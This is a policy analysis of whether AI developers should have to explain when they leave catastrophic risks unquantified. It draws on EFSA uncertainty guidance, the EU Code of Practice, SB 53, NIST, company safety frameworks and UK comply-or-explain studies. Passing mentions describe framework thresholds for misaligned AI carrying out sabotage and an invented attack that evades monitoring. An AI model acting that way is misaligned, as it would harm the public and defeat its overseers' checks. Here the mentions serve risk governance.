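The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on risks in food, already works under a standard much like the proposed rule. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) tells EFSA's assessors to quantify the combined effect of as many uncertainties as they can and to describe the rest in words. An uncertainty here is any gap in knowledge that could affect the answer.

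Assessors first list the gaps and define the question precisely. They then estimate a probability from data or expert judgement. Assessors who feel unable to do that can start with a range of 0% to 100% and rule out the parts that the evidence makes implausible. If they can't rule out any part of the range, they report the answer as unknown.

They can also combine rough limits without knowing how the errors are related. In an example that Benford and colleagues give, experts see less than a 10% chance that a food contains more than 10 mg of a substance per kilogram, and less than a 5% chance that consumption exceeds 0.2 kg a day. Intake can exceed 2 mg a day (10 × 0.2) only if at least one of those limits is wrong, so:

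P(intake over 2 mg a day) < 10% + 5% = 15%

This holds even if the two errors always occur together. The same method could avoid the problem of correlated errors in Murray and colleagues' ransomware model, though the result would be looser. If each of four factors had a 5% chance of exceeding its limit, the chance that at least one did would be at most 20%.

EFSA's assessors can describe probabilities in words only if they give the numerical range in brackets. Official definitions vary too much for the words to stand alone. "Very unlikely" means 5% to 10% at EFSA, 0% to 10% at the IPCC, and 5% to 20% in the US intelligence guidelines that *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested on 924 people. All of these scales are too coarse for catastrophes. EFSA's lowest term, "almost impossible", covers everything from 0% to 1%, so it would apply both to a 0.5% annual chance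 of a $4 billion intrusion into the financial system and to a chance 1,000 times smaller.

For each uncertainty that they leave unquantified, assessors must state:

- which part of the assessment it affects and what causes it
- why they couldn't include it in the calculation
- what they have assumed about it
- what could reduce it or make it quantifiable.

Risk assessors who leave an effect out of their probability estimate are not allowed to call it "negligible", "minor" or "likely". Benford and colleagues reason that anyone who can use such a word knows something about the size of the effect, and should include it in the probability, at least roughly.

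EFSA applies this ban to gaps within an assessment rather than to whole risks, but the same reasoning applies to both. A developer that knows enough to call a risk "low" can probably also say "below 10%", which makes it hard to claim that the risk can't be quantified. If it only means "lower than our other risks", which is a legitimate claim, it should say that. The ban can't apply in full to the proposed rule, which requires developers to describe how likely and how severe each harm is. A developer could satisfy both the ban and the rule by attaching a range to every word like "low", or by describing only what it knows about the mechanism and the direction of change.

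Some of EFSA's own assessors doubted probability judgements. One common objection was that they require extensive data. Benford and colleagues reply that experts can judge any well-defined question if they have at least some relevant evidence. Others worried that the numbers would be too precise, but assessors can widen the range. Neither reply shows that the resulting judgements are accurate.

*The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA)’s Approaches to Providing Guidance on Uncertainty* reports that EFSA's scientific panels tried out draft guidance on uncertainty for 12 months before the final version. EFSA and the European Commission held a workshop in 2021 for officials who use EFSA's advice, and these officials found accessible information about uncertainty useful and suggested improvements, according to EFSA's *Uncertainty in scientific assessments*. This is encouraging but weak evidence,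 since EFSA helped run the workshop and officials can find a document useful without making better decisions. Unlike EFSA, an AI developer would also be assessing a product it sells.

### Writing a rigorous assessment

A developer might write, "The model is unlikely to cause serious disruption to payment systems." Nobody could show this sentence to be wrong. It would need several changes to become a rigorous assessment.

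A qualitative risk assessment can tell its reader more if it describes a specific scenario. Benford and colleagues want a question defined so precisely that assessors would be sure to agree on the answer if they could carry out the right study. Budescu and colleagues warn that readers of an IPCC sentence about a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation may disagree about what counts as large and abrupt, as well as about the probability. A developer that refers to "serious disruption" should therefore specify a duration, a scale and a deadline. It should also list the steps an attacker would take to cause the disruption, so that a bank's security team can point out a missing one.

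A qualitative risk assessment should state its assumptions. Benford and colleagues warn that assessors who don't make assumptions explicitly will make them implicitly, often assuming that an unknown factor has no effect. A developer that doesn't mention stolen customer accounts, for example, has in effect assumed that nobody will use one to get past its safeguards.

Grading the evidence for each step is better than giving the whole assessment one grade. Evidence that a model can write exploits may be robust while evidence about who would use them is limited, and an overall grade of "medium" would hide the weak point. Mastrandrea and colleagues similarly advise authors to consider judging causes and effects separately when one finding depends on another.

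The developer should also say in advance what would change its conclusion. EFSA's assessors have to identify ways to reduce each unquantified uncertainty, but a developer could go further and name a specific finding that would make it revise its assessment. This is hard to fake, because outsiders can later check whether the finding emerged and whether the developer responded.

The assessment should also record disagreement among the assessors. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each member write down a judgement before the discussion starts. EFSA publishes its experts' names, judgements and reasoning, but not who said what. Withholding that information would matter even more inside a company, where a reviewer may be reluctant to disagree openly just before a launch.

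With these changes, the sentence about payment systems might become the following (the details are invented):

> We considered an attack within a year of release that stops a national payment system from processing most transactions for 24 hours. The attacker would need to get past our safeguards, find an unknown flaw, move into the core network and avoid detection. We have robust evidence that the model helps with finding the flaw, but limited evidence on avoiding detection, because we tested without active defenders. We assume that banks fix reported flaws within 30 days. The model makes this attack easier than its predecessor did. Two of our seven reviewers would have delayed release, because they expect attackers to use stolen accounts that are marked as trusted in our monitoring. We will reassess if we confirm one such case or if the banks' average repair time exceeds 30 days.

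Although a regulator couldn't calculate an expected loss from this paragraph, it could ask banks how quickly they fix flaws, commission a test with active defenders, and check a year later whether the developer had reassessed the risk on schedule.

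## What do current laws and company frameworks require when no number is given?

The European Union has come closest to the proposed rule. Its AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models pose "systemic risk", roughly meaning they are among the most capable and could do serious, widespread harm. A company can show it meets these duties by signing a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't on the list.

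In that chapter, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) calls for signatories to justify many of their choices, but not the choice to leave out a number.

### An estimate in any format

Before releasing a model, a signatory identifies the systemic risks, writes scenarios for each, gathers evidence, tests the model, works out how the harm could come about, estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable, in that order. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, such as using personalised persuasion to distort what large groups of people believe. Signatories must also look for other risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights.

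Measure 3.4 of the Code covers the estimate. A signatory has to estimate the probability and severity of harm for every risk it has identified, so it can't skip a risk because the data are poor. But the estimate "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". Samwald and colleagues give three examples of acceptable formats:

- a one-word score, such as "moderate" or "critical"
- a cell in a risk matrix, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact
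- a cell in a numerical matrix, with a percentage range and a range of damage in euros.

A developer could therefore rate harmful manipulation as "unlikely" with "high" impact without having to explain why it gave no percentage. Measure 3.4 doesn't define these words with numerical ranges either, so an official at the EU's AI Office, which oversees the Code, could easily misread them, as many of the IPCC's readers did.

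The Code might still require numbers indirectly. Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art risk estimation methods", and the glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond what developers accept as good practice. If quantitative models like the one in the SaferAI ransomware study become the forefront, a developer that only discusses a risk and chooses a word to describe it would fall short. A developer could reply that the Code gives a one-word score as an example. The most natural reading is probably that the method must be advanced but developers can choose how to report the result. On that reading, a developer could calculate a probability of 3% and report only "unlikely".

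Letting developers choose their own format also makes them hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that existing requirements leave developers considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risks. Developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so the AI Office can't readily tell whether one model is riskier than another. Requiring a written reason for each missing number wouldn't fix that, though it might show that two developers with the same data had made different choices.

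### Measurable tiers and dated forecasts

Measure 4.1 is stricter. For each identified risk, a signatory must define risk tiers that help it decide whether the risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Including risk estimates in the tiers is optional.

A tier can be measurable without indicating the probability of harm. For example, a developer might set a tier at the point where a model helps novices complete half the steps of a laboratory protocol (an invented figure).

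The Code lets signatories use other criteria when tiers don't suit a risk, except for the four risks on its fixed list. This exception matters most for harmful manipulation, which is on the list but is among the hardest risks to measure because its effects can be slow and spread across a population. A developer could set a tier for it by the share of people who change their minds after talking to a model in an experiment. For a risk outside the list, such as harm to public mental health, a developer could choose a different kind of criterion if it justified that choice in its framework. The Code doesn't separately require it to explain why a measurable tier wouldn't work.

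Each decision about acceptability must also include a safety margin. In the laboratory example, a developer that suspected its testers had missed some of the model's ability could act when novices completed 40% of the steps instead of 50%. It is much less clear what a margin below "moderate" would be. Samwald and colleagues say that the margin should take account of several uncertainties, including the historical accuracy of similar assessments. A developer can compare past probabilities with what happened, at least for common events, but it can learn little about its accuracy from past ratings of "moderate".

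The Code comes closest to requiring numbers in its rule on forecasts. Under Measure 1.1, for each risk that has tiers, a developer must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a time range or a probability distribution, and the developer must justify it and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind it. For example, a developer could estimate a 60% chance of having such a model by June 2027 and explain how fast test scores have been rising.

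It is partly reasonable to require a dated forecast of a capability but accept a single word for the harm it could cause, since developers have years of test scores from which to project capabilities and hardly any data on catastrophic attacks. But a developer that submits such forecasts can't plausibly claim that it never puts numbers on uncertain judgements. To leave the harm unquantified, it would need a reason that applies to the harm in particular.

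The Commission still offers signatories the July 2025 text. A Signatory Taskforce chaired by the AI Office discusses how to apply it. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes a meeting on 17 July 2026 about monitoring models after release, responding to competitors that take fewer precautions, and copyright. None of these topics would change the format of a risk estimate.

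### Reasons that the Code requires

A signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market, or up to 15 business days later in some cases. Measure 7.2 requires the report to contain "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". The signatory must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and update the report if one of them occurs.

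Measure 7.3 adds much of what a good qualitative assessment needs. The developer describes its risk models and its assumptions about how people will use the model. It compares the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. It also supplies at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can check whether a score means what the developer says it means.

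The Code uses comply or explain for other subjects. It lists security measures that developers should take against model theft. A developer can depart from many of these if it puts an alternative in place and justifies in the Model Report how the alternative achieves the same goal. Similarly, a developer that involves no independent external evaluator has to justify how it meets the conditions for going without one.

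The drafters therefore knew about comply-or-explain but didn't apply it to missing numbers, perhaps because there are agreed security practices for developers to depart from but no settled way to estimate catastrophic risk.

Measure 10.1 comes closest to the proposed explanation. Signatories must keep track of their key decisions about risk, and of their justifications for choosing a particular method if they rely on it to comply. They hand these over only if the AI Office asks. An official could use this power to ask why a developer chose a verbal estimate, but the developer might have recorded only why it chose its method, not why it rejected a quantitative one.

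Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that developers decide what "safe" means, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing, but nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them, which is close in spirit to comply or explain. Her criticism is somewhat too strong for signatories, who must describe how they decided to proceed with a model and keep records of other key decisions, but it is fairer when applied to what the public can see.

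The AI Office gets the Model Report with almost no redactions, but the public gets only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". Developers can remove commercially sensitive information from the summary, as well as details that would weaken their safeguards. Outside researchers might therefore never read a developer's explanation for a missing number.

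### California, New York and NIST

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it requires large developers to publish frameworks that describe how they manage risk, including risk from models they use only internally. The statute lists what a framework should cover, such as how the developer sets capability thresholds and how it reviews its safeguards before a release. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. The law doesn't specify whether the assessment should be in numbers or words.

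California's definition of catastrophic risk gives figures for severity, but for probability it says only "foreseeable and material". If a developer believed its model had a 0.1% chance of contributing to such a disaster in the next year, it would have to decide for itself whether that was material. Another developer could reach the opposite conclusion from the same estimate, and neither would have to publish the estimate.

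SB 53 requires explanations in two situations. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that redacts a published document must describe and justify the redaction, as far as it can without revealing the redacted information. A developer that replaced a numerical threshold with a verbal one would therefore probably have to justify the change publicly, but one that had never given a number would not have to explain why.

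New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. Large developers must publish information about their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, but they may describe risks in words. The incident reports could eventually be more useful for quantifying risk than any duty to explain, because they would supply some of the data that risk modellers lack.

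The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, with a provision that looks much more like the proposed rule. Under Measure 1.1, organisations should choose ways of measuring the risks they have identified, starting with the most significant, and properly document any risks that they will not or cannot measure. The distinction between "will not" and "cannot" is useful because a developer may have no method for estimating a risk, or may have one but consider it too expensive, and should explain which applies.

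However, NIST counts qualitative methods as measurement. A developer that rated a risk "low" after a structured discussion could say it had measured the risk and so had no duty to document it as unmeasured. Measure 1.1 also doesn't require the documentation to give a reason, and the organisation doesn't have to publish it.

| | Which risks must a developer assess? | Must it explain a missing number? | Who sees the assessment? |
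|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule | Every severe risk it identifies, always in words | Yes, for each risk | The public |
| EU Code | Every systemic risk it identifies, in any format | No | The AI Office, and often the public in summary |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risks, in any format | No | The public, in summary |
| NIST framework | The most significant risks first, in any format | No, but it should document unmeasured risks | Whoever the organisation chooses |

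### Where companies use numbers

Companies' own frameworks can go further than the law. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines some thresholds in detail, which makes it a good place to look for numbers. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

Anthropic's most precise threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The threshold also applies if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably involve automated research. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 9-fold. Progress at double the pace would then mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in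 one year, rather than 18-fold.

Anthropic compares the pace with the rate it would have expected without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained rate it has seen under those conditions, over at least three generations of models. Two researchers could still disagree about the expected rate, but they would be estimating the same quantity.

The other thresholds are defined mostly in words. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model could substitute for scarce human experts. Footnotes add that there are perhaps hundreds of such experts in the world, that the team using the model might have millions of dollars, and that the weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. For misaligned AI, the threshold is whether a system could plausibly carry out sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe".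 Anthropic doesn't say what the odds are now or how large an increase would be substantial, so it's unclear whether a rise from 1% to 2% would count, since it would double the risk but add only one percentage point.

OpenAI's clearest figure also concerns AI research. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets the Critical level for self-improvement partly by whether AI can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The Critical level for cybersecurity, which Astra reached, describes in words what a model can do. The framework also defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

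In the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale". The phrase seems to require a calculation, but the thresholds don't specify how much additional harm would count.

xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 has more exact limits. xAI aims for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Anyone with access to the tests could check these limits, but a low limit on a test isn't necessarily a low limit on risk. If 10,000 people sent one restricted request each, a model could answer nearly 500 of them and still meet the first target. How much harm followed would depend on what those people had asked for and what they did with the answers.

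| Framework | Examples with a figure | Examples in words |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Cost and pace of automated AI research | Misaligned AI, most of the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Pace of AI self-improvement, size of a severe harm | Critical level for cybersecurity |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | None in the thresholds described above | Cyberattacks, weapons |
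| xAI (August 2025) | Answers to restricted requests, dishonesty on a test | How test results relate to real harm |

None of the figures in the table is the probability of a disaster. The companies use numbers mainly for things they can observe themselves, such as how fast their research is going or how often a model refuses a request. This is consistent with missing data on attackers and victims being a real obstacle, though companies may also be more comfortable publishing a refusal rate than a probability of mass death.

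Companies less often give reasons for using words instead of numbers, and the reasons they give are mostly general. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, because AI is at an early stage and developing quickly. It admits that the resulting flexibility has a drawback, since developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds in equally general terms.

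Anthropic gives a more specific reason for one gap in its testing. Its threshold for automated research could in principle cover energy, robotics and weapons development, but the company tests only AI research for now, because that area probably suits current models best and is easier to assess. Readers can check this argument and ask for robotics tests once they become practical. A company could explain a missing probability in the same way.

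Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months, in which it must analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. The policy doesn't specify whether to do this in numbers. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) states conclusions in phrases such as "very unlikely" and "low". Under the policy, Anthropic must disclose each redaction in the public version and tries to give a brief reason for it, but it has no similar duty when it leaves out a probability.

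### Grading the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, researchers at SaferAI graded twelve company frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on every criterion and gave supporting quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each score. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

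The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of its peers on every criterion:

| Area | Median score | Score with the best practice of all peers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Companies have the least to learn from one another in risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds and deciding how much risk to accept. The researchers suggest that companies can borrow good governance from older industries, while some of the methods for analysing AI risks don't exist yet. This lends some support to companies that say the science is immature, but it doesn't explain why the median company is so far below what its peers have managed.

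Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. The researchers wanted a tolerance to state both probability and severity, for example a 0.1% annual chance of more than 1,000 deaths (an invented figure). A company that doesn't state its tolerance still sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders can't easily tell when it starts accepting more risk. Scores were also low because many frameworks used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable conditions, quantitative or qualitative. A company could have improved on that by describing in plain language what it would refuse to accept.

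Most companies scored close to zero on finding previously unknown risks. They tended to list familiar categories, such as cyberattacks and weapons, without a process for noticing new ones. The EU Code is stronger because it requires a structured search for risks and open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The proposed rule covers only identified risks, so it would add nothing to the search for unknown ones.

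The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do, and depend more on whether a commitment exists than on how good it is. Grading also involves judgement. SaferAI develops quantitative risk models itself, and it based the criteria on earlier work by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, and his colleagues. A company that favours a different approach could reasonably object to some criteria, but the finding that its commitments are vague would be harder to dispute because readers can check the quotations.

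The researchers found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. Anthropic has since changed a major commitment, but it published its reasons and a log of changes. In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever competitors did. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could be less safe, though this argument is open to dispute.

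The change also makes missing numbers more important, because Anthropic may now justify going ahead partly on the grounds that its models add little to the risk other developers already create. Outsiders will find it hard to check that claim if nobody has estimated the total risk or Anthropic's share of it. According to CADE, the AI Office said at the July 2026 taskforce meeting that developers should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

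OpenAI may be next to revise its thresholds. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as Astra approached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites Astra and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as signs of growing risk. If the rewrite materially changes the framework, SB 53 will require OpenAI to publish a justification within 30 days, even if the new version contains no more numbers than the old one.

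## Has comply or explain worked in corporate governance?

AI companies have only just started to write the justifications that SB 53 and the EU Code require, so we can learn little yet from their quality. Companies listed in London have been explaining their departures from a governance code since the Cadbury Code of 1992. In four studies, researchers and regulators have examined more than 3,000 cases in which a British or other European company departed from its national code. They found that companies follow most provisions but usually give poor reasons for departing from the rest.

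### Principles, provisions and reasons

The UK Corporate Governance Code consists of principles and provisions. The principles are broad enough for any company to apply. One is that the chair should show objective judgement throughout their tenure. The provisions are more specific. For example, a chair should leave within nine years of joining the board, and an outsider should help review the board's performance at least every three years. A company must apply every principle, but it can depart from a provision if it explains why.

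The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) maintains the Code, but the duty to report on it comes from the Listing Rules of another regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The FCA's *UKLR 6 Equity shares (commercial companies)* requires each annual report to state how the company has applied the principles, in a way that lets shareholders evaluate what it did, and whether it followed every relevant provision all year. If it didn't, it must name the provisions, say how long any continuing departure lasted and give its reasons. A company can therefore keep the same chair for fifteen years and still meet its legal duty, as long as it discloses and explains the departure.

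Auditors have to review what the company says about only seven provisions, mostly on audit and internal control. They don't have to check an explanation for a chair's long tenure, so judging it is still up to shareholders. *Applying 'Comply-or-Explain'* (Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts, 2009) sets out the theory that when shareholders sell over an unjustified departure from the code, the share price falls, which gives the board a reason to behave better. Researchers often support this with a 2002 McKinsey survey in which fund managers said they would pay an average of 14% more for a well-governed company in Europe or North America, though they may not do so in practice.

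### How good were the explanations?

For *Corporate Governance in the UK*, Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno (2005) read the annual reports from December 1998 to June 2004 of 245 non-financial companies in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest companies listed in London. For each of eight provisions, they recorded whether the company complied that year and, if not, what reason it gave.

Average compliance with the eight provisions rose from 76.7% at the start to 91.4% at the end. The largest increases came in two areas where the 1998 code went further than Cadbury's. The share of companies that limited directors' contracts to a year's notice or less rose from 35% to 80%, and the share with a senior non-executive director, who can hear concerns that people don't want to take to the chair, rose from 57% to 92%.

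The explanations were much less impressive. Companies gave no reason for an average of 17% of the almost 1,600 departures, although the rules required one. The researchers classed an explanation as specific if it contained facts about the company that somebody could verify, and as general otherwise. Roughly six in ten departures had a general explanation and two in ten had a specific one.

Two companies without a senior non-executive director show the difference between a vague explanation and a specific one. Reuters wrote in 1999 that the appointment was "unnecessary at present". BBA, an engineering and aviation group, wrote in 1998 that three new non-executives had joined in the past 12 months and that the board needed time to settle before choosing one of them. A shareholder could check BBA's reason and ask about it again the next year. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues didn't judge whether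 specific reasons made business sense, so two in ten is a generous estimate of how many explanations were good.

Companies elsewhere in Europe did little better. In 2009 the shareholder adviser RiskMetrics and several partners completed the *Study on Monitoring and Enforcement Practices in Corporate Governance* for the European Commission, which sampled 270 listed companies in 18 countries. BoardAgenda's *Comply-or-explain depends on explanations* (2011) reports that they examined 1,141 explanations and found 39% sufficiently informative. For departures on directors' pay, the figure was only 27%. Companies in France, Sweden, the Netherlands and the UK gave the best explanations, and companies in Denmark, Hungary, Portugal and Spain the worst.

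Sweden's code was unusually precise. It required companies to name each rule they hadn't followed, give the reason and describe what they did instead. The European Commission cited this as a good example in a 2011 consultation paper, arguing that many weak explanations came from companies misunderstanding what they had to write. Sweden's good result fits that argument, but Sweden differs from Spain in many other ways.

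Galle (2014), in *‘Comply or explain’ in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the UK*, studied 237 annual accounts from 2005 to 2007 and similarly found high compliance but inadequate explanations. A company's size and how long its country had used comply or explain both helped predict how well the company applied it.

The regulator gave the harshest assessment. The FRC's *Improving the quality of ‘comply or explain’ reporting* (2021) reports a total of 74 departures in a random sample of 100 companies. The FRC considered only four of the explanations high-quality.

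| Study | Sample | What an explanation needed | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faure-Grimaud and colleagues | 245 UK companies, 1998–2004 | Specific facts that a reader could verify | About 20% |
| RiskMetrics | 270 companies in 18 EU countries, 2009 | Specific facts, or a statement that the company was moving towards compliance | 39% |
| FRC | 100 UK companies, reviewed in 2020 | High quality, with insight into how the company governs itself | 5% |

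The table can't be read as a trend, because the tests differ so much in strictness. RiskMetrics passed companies for saying that they were on their way to complying, which would probably not have satisfied the FRC on its own. But on each test, most explanations failed.

Seidl and his co-authors collected 708 departures from governance codes, reported in the compliance statements of 257 large companies in Britain and Germany. Two of them classified each departure separately, then compared results. Some companies only disclosed the departure. Others described what they did instead but didn't say why, or gave what the researchers call an "empty justification". Companies that gave real reasons cited factors such as their size, structure, industry or need for time to adapt to a new provision.

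Some companies argued that the provision itself was unsound, whereas the Cadbury Committee had in mind companies that claimed to be exceptions to a sound rule. An AI developer that called all probabilities of catastrophe meaningless would be making the same kind of objection as these companies. One that was waiting for six months of misuse data would be asking for time to adapt. Both developers might be sincere, but a regulator can check after six months whether the second has produced its estimate and has no such date for checking on the first.

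### Did shareholders react?

Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found little sign that companies improved their explanations, as they should have done if shareholders punished weak ones. Most companies repeated the same kind of explanation every year until they switched to full compliance. Most of those that stopped complying with a provision gave no explanation. Only one company in the sample gave a specific reason for a new departure that was more than temporary.

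The researchers also compared the companies' share returns. Full compliance made no significant difference, but the quality of explanations did. Companies that either complied fully or gave specific explanations returned 5% a year more than those that gave general explanations or none. The gap grew to more than 12% when the researchers compared companies of similar size and valuation. Companies that departed from the code and explained why well did about as well as those that complied.

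The researchers suggest that the 12% gap in returns arose because a poor explanation is a symptom of a poorly run company, and investors weren't paying attention to explanations. If they had been, they would have marked the shares down straight away, and anyone who bought at the lower price would have earned a normal return. The gap could also have other causes. The researchers didn't adjust for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising, and the period included the end of the technology boom. The result suggests that explanations contain useful information, but it isn't evidence that writing better ones raises returns, or that having to write them makes a company better run.

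The supermarket chain Morrison departed from six of the eight provisions and explained this badly or not at all. Shareholders apparently didn't mind while the business did well. In July 2004, after taking over its rival Safeway, Morrison issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history, and three more soon followed. Shareholders pressed for changes only after these warnings. The company appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and four more by September. By July 2005 its shares had fallen nearly 40% behind the FTSE 100.

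Shareholders had been able to read about Morrison's board for years but objected only after losses. They could still replace the directors and wait for the shares to recover. Readers who ignored a weak explanation of a catastrophic AI risk might not be able to correct their mistake. Shareholder pressure also led the company to comply rather than explain itself better, which the researchers think is typical.

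### The record since 2020

In its 2021 publication, the FRC was especially unhappy with explanations about chairs. Provision 9 says a chair should be independent when appointed and shouldn't also be the chief executive. Sixteen companies disclosed a departure from it, and the FRC found none of their explanations satisfactory. Other companies didn't disclose their departures. One had a chair who had been on the board for over 20 years but didn't acknowledge that this departed from the nine-year limit.

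The number of companies disclosing at least one departure has since fallen, then partly recovered. The figures up to 2025 come from the FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025), and the last comes from the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026). The two most recent samples each contained 100 companies.

| FRC review | Companies disclosing a departure |
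|---|---|
| 2022 | 73 |
| 2023 | 63 |
| 2024 | 28 |
| 2025 | 25 |
| 2026 | 39 |

A good part of the fall is probably due to one provision, introduced in the 2018 Code, that executives' pension contributions should match those of the wider workforce. Most companies in the 2020 sample hadn't yet done this for all their directors, often because of existing contracts. By 2025 only three companies in the sample were still explaining a departure from it. In its *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2024), the FRC attributed that year's drop in departures mainly to increased compliance.

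The rise to 39 is harder to interpret. A gap that large would occur only about 3% of the time if both samples were random and nothing had changed, so it probably isn't just luck. But the 2026 review was the first to cover reports under the revised 2024 Code. It was also the first in which the FRC looked separately at small companies, which it found departed slightly more often. The FRC welcomed the increase as a sign that companies were using the Code's flexibility.

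The quality of explanations has improved less clearly. FM magazine's *UK FRC* reported that in 2023 the regulator was still finding unexplained departures and boilerplate. In FRC (2025), the regulator said that companies were increasingly giving clear and specific reasons, but a year later it called the quality inconsistent and in need of improvement. The 2026 review also found that companies too often reported what their boards had discussed or decided without saying what changed as a result. If an AI developer similarly described a long debate about a missing number, readers couldn't tell whether the debate had made any difference.

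### Five criteria for a good explanation

New guidance from the regulator, the FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (March 2026), reports that several companies claimed full compliance when they had clearly departed from one or more provisions. The FRC points out that a reader who discovers this will wonder what else in the annual report is wrong.

According to the guidance, a good explanation should:

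1. set out the context and background
2. give a convincing rationale for the alternative that the company has chosen
3. consider any risks and describe what the company is doing about them
4. say whether the company intends to comply, and when
5. be understandable and persuasive.

The FRC's examples of weak explanations concern Provision 9. In one, the company says only that its non-executive directors have determined that the chair "continues to lead the Board effectively". The FRC's example of a good explanation is from Rolls-Royce, which departed from a provision that the chair of a pay committee should already have served on one for 12 months. The table compares the two explanations.

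| Criterion | Weak example | Rolls-Royce |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Doesn't say why the chair wasn't independent | The previous committee chair left at the end of 2019, and Irene Dorner took over after five months on the committee |
| Rationale | The directors are satisfied with the chair | Dorner had attended six of the committee's meetings, knew the company's finances from four years on the audit committee, and had been an HR manager for 55,000 staff at HSBC |
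| Risks | None mentioned | None named, though her experience answers the obvious worry |
| Timescale | None | The dates show that she would have served 12 months by August 2020 |
| Clear and persuasive | Almost any company could have written it | Shareholders could check most of the facts |

The FRC credits Rolls-Royce with meeting all five criteria, but this is generous on the third, which concerns risks. A fuller explanation might have said what could go wrong when a newcomer takes charge of executives' pay.

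A well-documented excuse can also meet the criteria. In its 2025 review, the FRC gives an example of a "more robust" explanation for skipping an external review of the board. The company had been due to hold one in 2021. It says it considered one every year but decided each time that so many directors had changed that a review would be of limited benefit. It held internal reviews instead, using a survey run by a third party, and promised to decide during 2025 on the best method for that year. This is far more informative than a weaker example in the same review, in which a company says that an anonymous questionnaire was sufficient. But the external review was by then several years late, and the company still hadn't promised to hold one. An AI developer could postpone its first estimate of a risk in the same way, giving a sensible reason each year.

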